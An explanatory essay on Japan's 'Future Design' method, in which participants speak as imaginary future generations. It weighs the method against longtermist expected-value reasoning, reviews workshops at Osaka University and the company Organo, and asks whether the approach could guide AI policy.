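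John thinks the mandate might be enough to make members take the future seriously. He cites a survey from Saijo's institute in which a sizable minority of parents chose a different party when asked to vote on their children's behalf. But members might still give in to public pressure, impatience or corruption, or have the wrong values. So he would also pay each member a pension bonus, which auditors would set about thirty years later according to how well the assembly had served the people who came after it. Unlike an imaginary future generation, these auditors would have lived with the consequences.

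A single audit gives members a reason to look about thirty years ahead. To extend that horizon, John would have each assembly audit the one from thirty years before, and the next assembly judge both that assembly's own policies and its auditing. Members who wanted a good bonus would have to reward their predecessors in a way their successors would approve of.

The economist Charlotte Siegmann works out in an appendix when this can succeed. Suppose auditors enjoy giving away a bonus, even an undeserved one, and this pleasure is worth a fraction γ of receiving the same sum themselves. The prospect of losing their own bonus in thirty years deters them. They discount that bonus by a fraction δ, to allow for impatience and the chance that they will die or a government will abolish the scheme, so each yen of it is worth 1 − δ yen to them now. For the deterrent to work, their own bonus for honest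 auditing must be at least γ/(1 − δ) times the one they would give away.

If γ is smaller than 1 − δ, the ratio γ/(1 − δ) is below one and the bonuses can stay modest. If γ is larger, each generation needs a bigger bonus than the last, and the scheme becomes unaffordable. If, for illustration, δ were 0.8 and γ were 0.1, the ratio would be 0.5. With γ at 0.3, it would be 1.5, so the bonuses would have to grow by half every generation.

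Even when the condition holds, honest auditing is only one possible result. If every assembly expects the next one to pay its bonus regardless of its policies, they can all adopt short-sighted policies and still be paid. John replies that the mandate gives assemblies an obvious standard to agree on, and that a legislature would probably abolish an assembly that ignored it. This is plausible, but the bonus then depends on the same sense of duty it was supposed to reinforce.

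John concedes that nobody has tried anything like this. He thinks it could get policymakers to look a hundred to a thousand years ahead, but probably not a million. However, he expects the interests of nearer and more distant generations to overlap a good deal. He lets each assembly decide what counts as a good life and how to rank outcomes, so its members would not have to reason by expected value.

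John's bonus works through self-interest, while Saijo wants people to care about future generations for their own sake. The rule that the movement tried in Nepal, which has people record their reasons for later generations to read, is much cheaper than the bonus and does not need a thirty-year wait. The rule and the bonus could also work together, since John's auditors would need good records of why their predecessors acted as they did.

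### Guesswork on both sides

The main objection to imaginary future generations is that they express the guesses of people alive today, who aren't accountable to anyone in 2060. Defenders can reply that the workshops aren't meant to make predictions. *The Challenges Ahead for “Future Design” Studies*, from the Japanese economic policy institute RIETI, describes the method as conceiving a desirable future from future people's perspective, then designing policy to bring it about. This reply works well when the question is what a town should value, but poorly when the advice depends on facts, as it did with the household water recycling that Suita's employees imagined.

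On accountability, Saijo points out that nobody can draw lots among people who do not exist yet. He says participants in Yahaba voted on specific proposals that fitted the town's strategic goals. He also suggests that the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, should deliberate as imaginary leaders of 2050, because they already have an elected mandate. Those leaders would be answerable for their advice, but only to today's voters, whose short-term interests are the reason he wanted new institutions.

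Expected-value estimates for the far future are guesses too, and small changes in them can greatly affect the result. Founders Pledge quotes Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, and another researcher's range of 0.1% to 1%. A project that removed a hundredth of that risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 1,000 on Ord's figure, but by only one in 100,000 on the lowest figure.

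Estimates of how much future is at stake are equally shaky. Founders Pledge calculates that if the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has less than a 37% chance of surviving another thousand years. At that rate, its expected remaining lifetime is only about 1,000 years, compared with about 10,000 at a tenth of the risk. An error in this estimate multiplies any error in the estimate of what a project achieves.

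Founders Pledge responds by favouring research and flexible measures that help against several dangers, since waiting a few years to learn more sacrifices little compared with the whole future. This approach is sensible, and the grant to Saijo's institute fits it well, but it gives up some of the precision that made expected value attractive for ranking causes.

Tiny probabilities are a separate problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. In the invented example, the second project would still win if it lowered the risk by only one in 500 million, which nobody could reliably tell apart from one in a million or from zero. Longtermists can reply that the dangers they worry about are not remote, and Ord's 10% is not tiny. But the calculation uses the difference that one donor or one town can make to such a danger, which may still be minute.

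### Is it a non-Western alternative?

Future Design can look like a non-Western alternative to longtermism, because it began in Japan, where most of its practice still takes place, and because Saijo criticises the Western political tradition. In the Intergenerational Foundation's *Designing the world with future generations in mind* (2022), he writes that the freedom and equality gained since the French Revolution left out future generations, and that this has suppressed people's futurability.

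But both he and MacAskill want to extend those ideals. *What We Owe the Past*, a critique of MacAskill's philosophy, reports that he sees longtermism as a continuation of struggles for civil rights. He accepts that future people can't have real political power, but says the living can act as their "trustees". Forming an imaginary future generation is one way to do that.

The movement's other roots are mixed. The Haudenosaunee precedent is neither Western nor Japanese, and Saijo learned of it after he had proposed his Ministry of the Future. The dilemma game, with its paid players and control groups, comes from experimental economics. Longtermism has also been compared with Indigenous thought, sometimes unfavorably. A 2023 essay on the website Resilience sarcastically calls it "Seventh Generation 2.0". The label "Japanese" is accurate for Future Design, but "non-Western" is only half true,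 and "alternative" is hard to reconcile with a grant from Founders Pledge.

Longtermism is a moral view about what matters, and Future Design is a procedure for making decisions, so people can combine them. MacAskill uses something like role play in an essay for a general audience, where he asks readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, and says that morality is at its core about putting ourselves in others' shoes. In The Bookseller's *William MacAskill on influencing the lives of future generations*, he says that imagining future lives helps in "making their interests more salient to us".

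A ministry could use expected value to choose which dangers a workshop should discuss, and tell participants how likely each one is. The participants could then decide, as residents of 2060, what they would want people today to give up. If they understood the numbers and still preferred the certain 1,000 life-years, someone who ranks projects strictly by expected value would have to call that a mistake. The ministry would then have to decide whether to use the calculation to inform the participants or to overrule them.

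## Could it help govern technologies with long-lasting effects?

The Haber-Bosch process, which Saijo uses as a cautionary tale, is a good test of what the future role could reveal about a new technology. In his 2022 slides, Saijo begins the story in 1898, when the chemist William Crookes warned British scientists that food production was falling behind population and that many people would starve from about 1930. Crookes thought the only solution was to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. In 1913 the German company BASF opened a plant at Oppau that did this on an industrial scale.

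In a declaration for the Future Design Research Center, Saijo describes what followed. According to the Japanese version, cheap fertiliser made mass production of grain possible, the population soared, and farmers fed much of the extra grain to livestock. The ammonia also went into explosives for both world wars and for the recent wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

Suppose a group of Germans had met in 1913 and spoken as residents of 1950. They would probably have supported the Haber-Bosch process, since people in 1950 would be eating food grown with its fertiliser. A chemist among them might also have foreseen its use in explosives, because manufacturers already made explosives from nitrates. The damage to the nitrogen cycle would have been much harder to foresee, because it came from using fertiliser on a scale nobody had yet seen. The group could have asked for research into where the surplus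 nitrogen would go, but only if somebody already suspected a problem.

Foreseeing the explosives would not have given them any control either. BASF owned the plant, Germany was at war a year later, and other countries later built their own plants.

### When researchers take the role

The closest evidence comes from materials scientists in Osaka who took the role of an imaginary future generation to plan their own research. *Designing research strategy and technology innovation for sustainability* (Hara, Miura and colleagues, 2023) describes discussions among 17 students and four faculty members from one area of their university's materials division. Two groups discussed hydrothermal reactions, which take place in water at high temperature and pressure, and two discussed slag, a by-product of steelmaking. Japan generates 40 million tonnes of slag a year. Hydrothermal treatment can turn slag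 and waste glass into porous materials for insulation or filters.

The groups met three times, for about three hours each, in December 2019 and January 2020. At the first meeting, they chose the most important research for their laboratory over the next five years from their present-day perspective. At the second, they studied a timeline of the field, compiled from 60 papers, and wrote advice to earlier researchers. At the third, they spoke as materials scientists of 2050 and advised the laboratory of 2020.

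| Group | Proposals as themselves | Proposals as people of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrothermal 1 | Heat-dissipating materials from porous glass; watching reactions as they happen | Purifying drinking water |
| Hydrothermal 2 | Extracting rare earths from seabed minerals | Understanding very hot, pressurised water, to obtain hydrogen |
| Slag 1 | Measuring the properties of hot slag; making slag porous | Materials for cyborgs; a theory of traditional crafts |
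| Slag 2 | New materials from slag | Porous metals that biodegrade |

The second slag group had imagined a great earthquake before 2050, after which manufacturers assumed that things would break. The participants also rated 17 criteria for choosing research, from environmental load to the likelihood of winning awards. Hara and colleagues report that these criteria changed along with the proposals.

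The proposals changed, but the role may not have been the only reason. Four weeks and a history session separated the first and third discussions, and the organisers had just given a talk about climate change and other long-term problems, in which they presented imaginary future generations as an effective method. Hara and colleagues nevertheless write that the two discussions differed only in perspective. The new proposals are also not clearly better. The paper lists the energy needed to heat water as an obstacle to hydrothermal processing, and purifying unlimited drinking water this way would take a great deal of energy.

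A second study examined how promising hydrothermal technology itself was. The University of Osaka (2026) reports that 18 students and five faculty members met four times in four fixed groups, taking the future role in the last two sessions. After each session, they rated the importance of seven indicators for judging the technology. When they took the future role, their ratings changed, as did the uses they imagined for the technology and their views on what it would need to do. The university's summary doesn't list the indicators or give the size of the changes. In Osaka University's *Using ‘time travel’ to think about technology* (2024), Hara says the participants also judged the technology's feasibility differently.

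Neither the summary nor the university's list of cases mentions any research that the laboratory started or dropped as a result. Whether the research changed is the most important outcome for a method meant to redirect it, and five years would have been long enough to check.

### A company that kept using it

Organo, a Japanese water engineering company, began a three-year project with the Osaka team in 2019. In the first year, about 20 employees from research and corporate planning met six times in five groups to decide what the company should develop over the next ten years. Hara reports in *Future Design and Industrial Innovation* that participants speaking as people of 2050 came up with more new ideas and imagined entirely new uses for the company's technology. They also gave less weight to clients' wishes, standing out from competitors, and business models. In a further exercise in 2021,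 participants gave more weight to environmental problems and social needs, and less to business considerations and company policy.

Hara interprets this as a shift from short-term profit to long-term profit and benefits for society. That may be partly right, but a company that pays less attention to its clients isn't necessarily looking further ahead, just as Suita's water staff weren't necessarily doing so when they gave less weight to a safe supply.

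Organo kept using the method after the joint project ended, to choose research themes and to train staff. This is more persuasive than the questionnaires, because the company gave up employees' working time to do it. However, Hara does not identify a product or research programme that came out of the exercises.

Joint research with Panasonic may eventually provide a larger test. The Hara Laboratory announced the research in March 2026 and added an exercise at the company to its list of cases in June. By late July, the laboratory had posted no findings on its news page.

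### Has anyone tried it on AI?

Krznaric wrote in 2020 that multiple studies had found that people in the future role favoured more transformative plans, including when they discussed "the future impacts of AI". He names no study on AI, and searches have found none. None of the 33 cases listed by the University of Osaka concerns AI policy, although its laboratory has since raised the count to 36. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put AI policy to an imaginary future generation or used a language model to speak for one.

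The nearest case is an exercise the electronics company NEC ran with Hara's laboratory in 2024. Employees of nine companies, officials from one local government and students spoke as people of 2050 about climate and disasters, wellbeing and healthcare. They discussed what digital technology could do about these problems. AI policy also has to cover the problems the technology itself might cause and what developers should be allowed to build.

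In the first Osaka laboratory study, all four groups imagined a 2050 in which advanced AI was part of everyday life. One group expected people to grow nostalgic for handmade things and so recommended research on traditional crafts. Participants can therefore picture how AI might change what people value. But their task was to choose materials research, and AI was only the background, so the exercise can't settle the effective altruist's worry that role-players will overlook unfamiliar dangers.

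Using a language model as the future person would be cheap, and organisers could simulate hundreds of different residents of 2050. But the model would have learned mostly from the writing of people alive today or already dead. Using it to discuss AI policy would also create a kind of conflict of interest, because its developer might be one of the companies the policy would regulate.

### From water pipes to AI

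Advocates think the method could be useful beyond towns. *The Promise of Future Design*, a brief from the School of International Futures (SOIF), says its applications range from local planning and budgeting to broader policy and governance. But water pipes are a fairly easy subject. A town knows roughly how long a pipe lasts, has engineers who can explain the options, owns the system, and will have residents who benefit if it pays for repairs. AI policy has none of these advantages to the same degree.

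In late 2026, experts disagree about what AI will be able to do by 2030, let alone 2050. They also disagree about how quickly people and organisations will adapt, which could determine how quickly AI has an effect even if the technology improves rapidly.

If AI matched the best human experts by 2030, a resident of 2050 would have lived with it for twenty years. If that didn't happen until 2040, the resident would have lived with it for only ten, and many institutions might still be adapting if they changed slowly. Residents of these different futures would probably give different advice about schools, jobs or how fast to build the next system. Organisers who choose one of these futures therefore largely determine the advice, but if they leave the choice to the participants, a group may follow whoever sounds most confident about AI.

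Nakagawa's manual makes this worse with its instruction to imagine a future whose people feel grateful to us. That instruction excludes futures in which AI has gone badly wrong, and preventing those is one of the main purposes of AI policy.

One answer is to offer several futures. The Ministry of Finance's *いにしえの人々（2020年代の人々）の未来想像会話カード*, a set of conversation cards for workshops, presents its predictions as things that "may" happen. In the cards on consumption, people may choose goods that are good for the planet, remaking old things may become the height of fashion, or machines may make food to suit each person's body. This is better than a single official vision, but all three predictions are rather pleasant. For AI, organisers could give each group a different future, including some bad ones, and look for recommendations that every group supports. Every group might support a rule that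 companies must report serious accidents, but they might not all support a large retraining programme, because its value depends on which jobs are left.

Advocates also suggest briefing participants with expert evidence, which they have some experience of doing. When Suita's staff planned for carbon neutrality in 2022, researchers first modelled how electric cars, solar panels and the use of car batteries to power homes might spread by 2030 and 2050. They then gave the staff estimates of the effects on costs and emissions.

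Hara, Fuchigami and colleagues (2024), in *Compatible effects of adopting imaginary future generations and systems thinking*, tested another aid, diagrams in which arrows link causes to effects, with 11 employees of five companies and 15 students. They introduced the diagrams in the fourth of five workshops. They had worried that working through cause and effect would pull participants back into present-day thinking, but the questionnaires suggested that people could use the diagrams while keeping the future viewpoint. Hara reports that in a follow-up survey, 64% agreed at least somewhat that the future role had given them new ideas or perspectives.

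Diagrams and models help most when experts broadly agree on what causes what. An AI workshop would need to hear from experts who disagree, including some who don't work for AI companies. It would also need to move quickly, because the briefing for a six-month series on AI could be out of date before the last meeting. Hara and colleagues' five workshops took two months. Choosing 2035 as the future year would make the role easier to imagine and the evidence less speculative, but participants would then speak mostly for their older selves.

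A workshop also needs somebody who can act on its advice. The evidence supports trying this with an AI developer more than with a parliament, because the Osaka and Organo exercises were about choosing research. A company could ask its staff to look back from 2035 on the systems it plans to build, and publish what it changed as a result. This trial would be modest and easy to check. But competition could make it hard for the company to follow a recommendation to slow down.

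Competition between countries creates the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries can each gain 10 now by rushing out a risky AI system, and that if either does so, people in both will lose 50 in 2050. People of 2050 in both countries would want both to hold back. But if one country goes ahead, the other gives up 10 by holding back and its descendants still lose 50. An imaginary future person who understood this could reasonably advise joining the race. The dilemma game omits this problem because each group's successors receive whatever it leaves them, and no rival can take it first.

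Saijo's proposal that the G7's leaders deliberate as leaders of 2050 is the most direct answer to the problems of authority and borders, but the G7 has not adopted it. The leaders could make binding commitments to one another, which no group of residents can do. However, the G7 does not include China, one of the main developers of AI. An imaginary leader of 2050 would also be leading a particular country, and might be pleased that it had won the race to develop AI. Imada and co-authors found favouritism towards compatriots, which adds to this concern.

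It might work better to have people from several countries speak together as residents of the same 2050, without assigning them a nation to defend. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025), in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, have already asked ordinary people in several countries, including Nigeria, about the future of generative AI and compared their answers. Organisers could add the future role to dialogues like these fairly cheaply. The participants could not commit their governments to anything, so they would still have to persuade the leaders whom Saijo wants to include.
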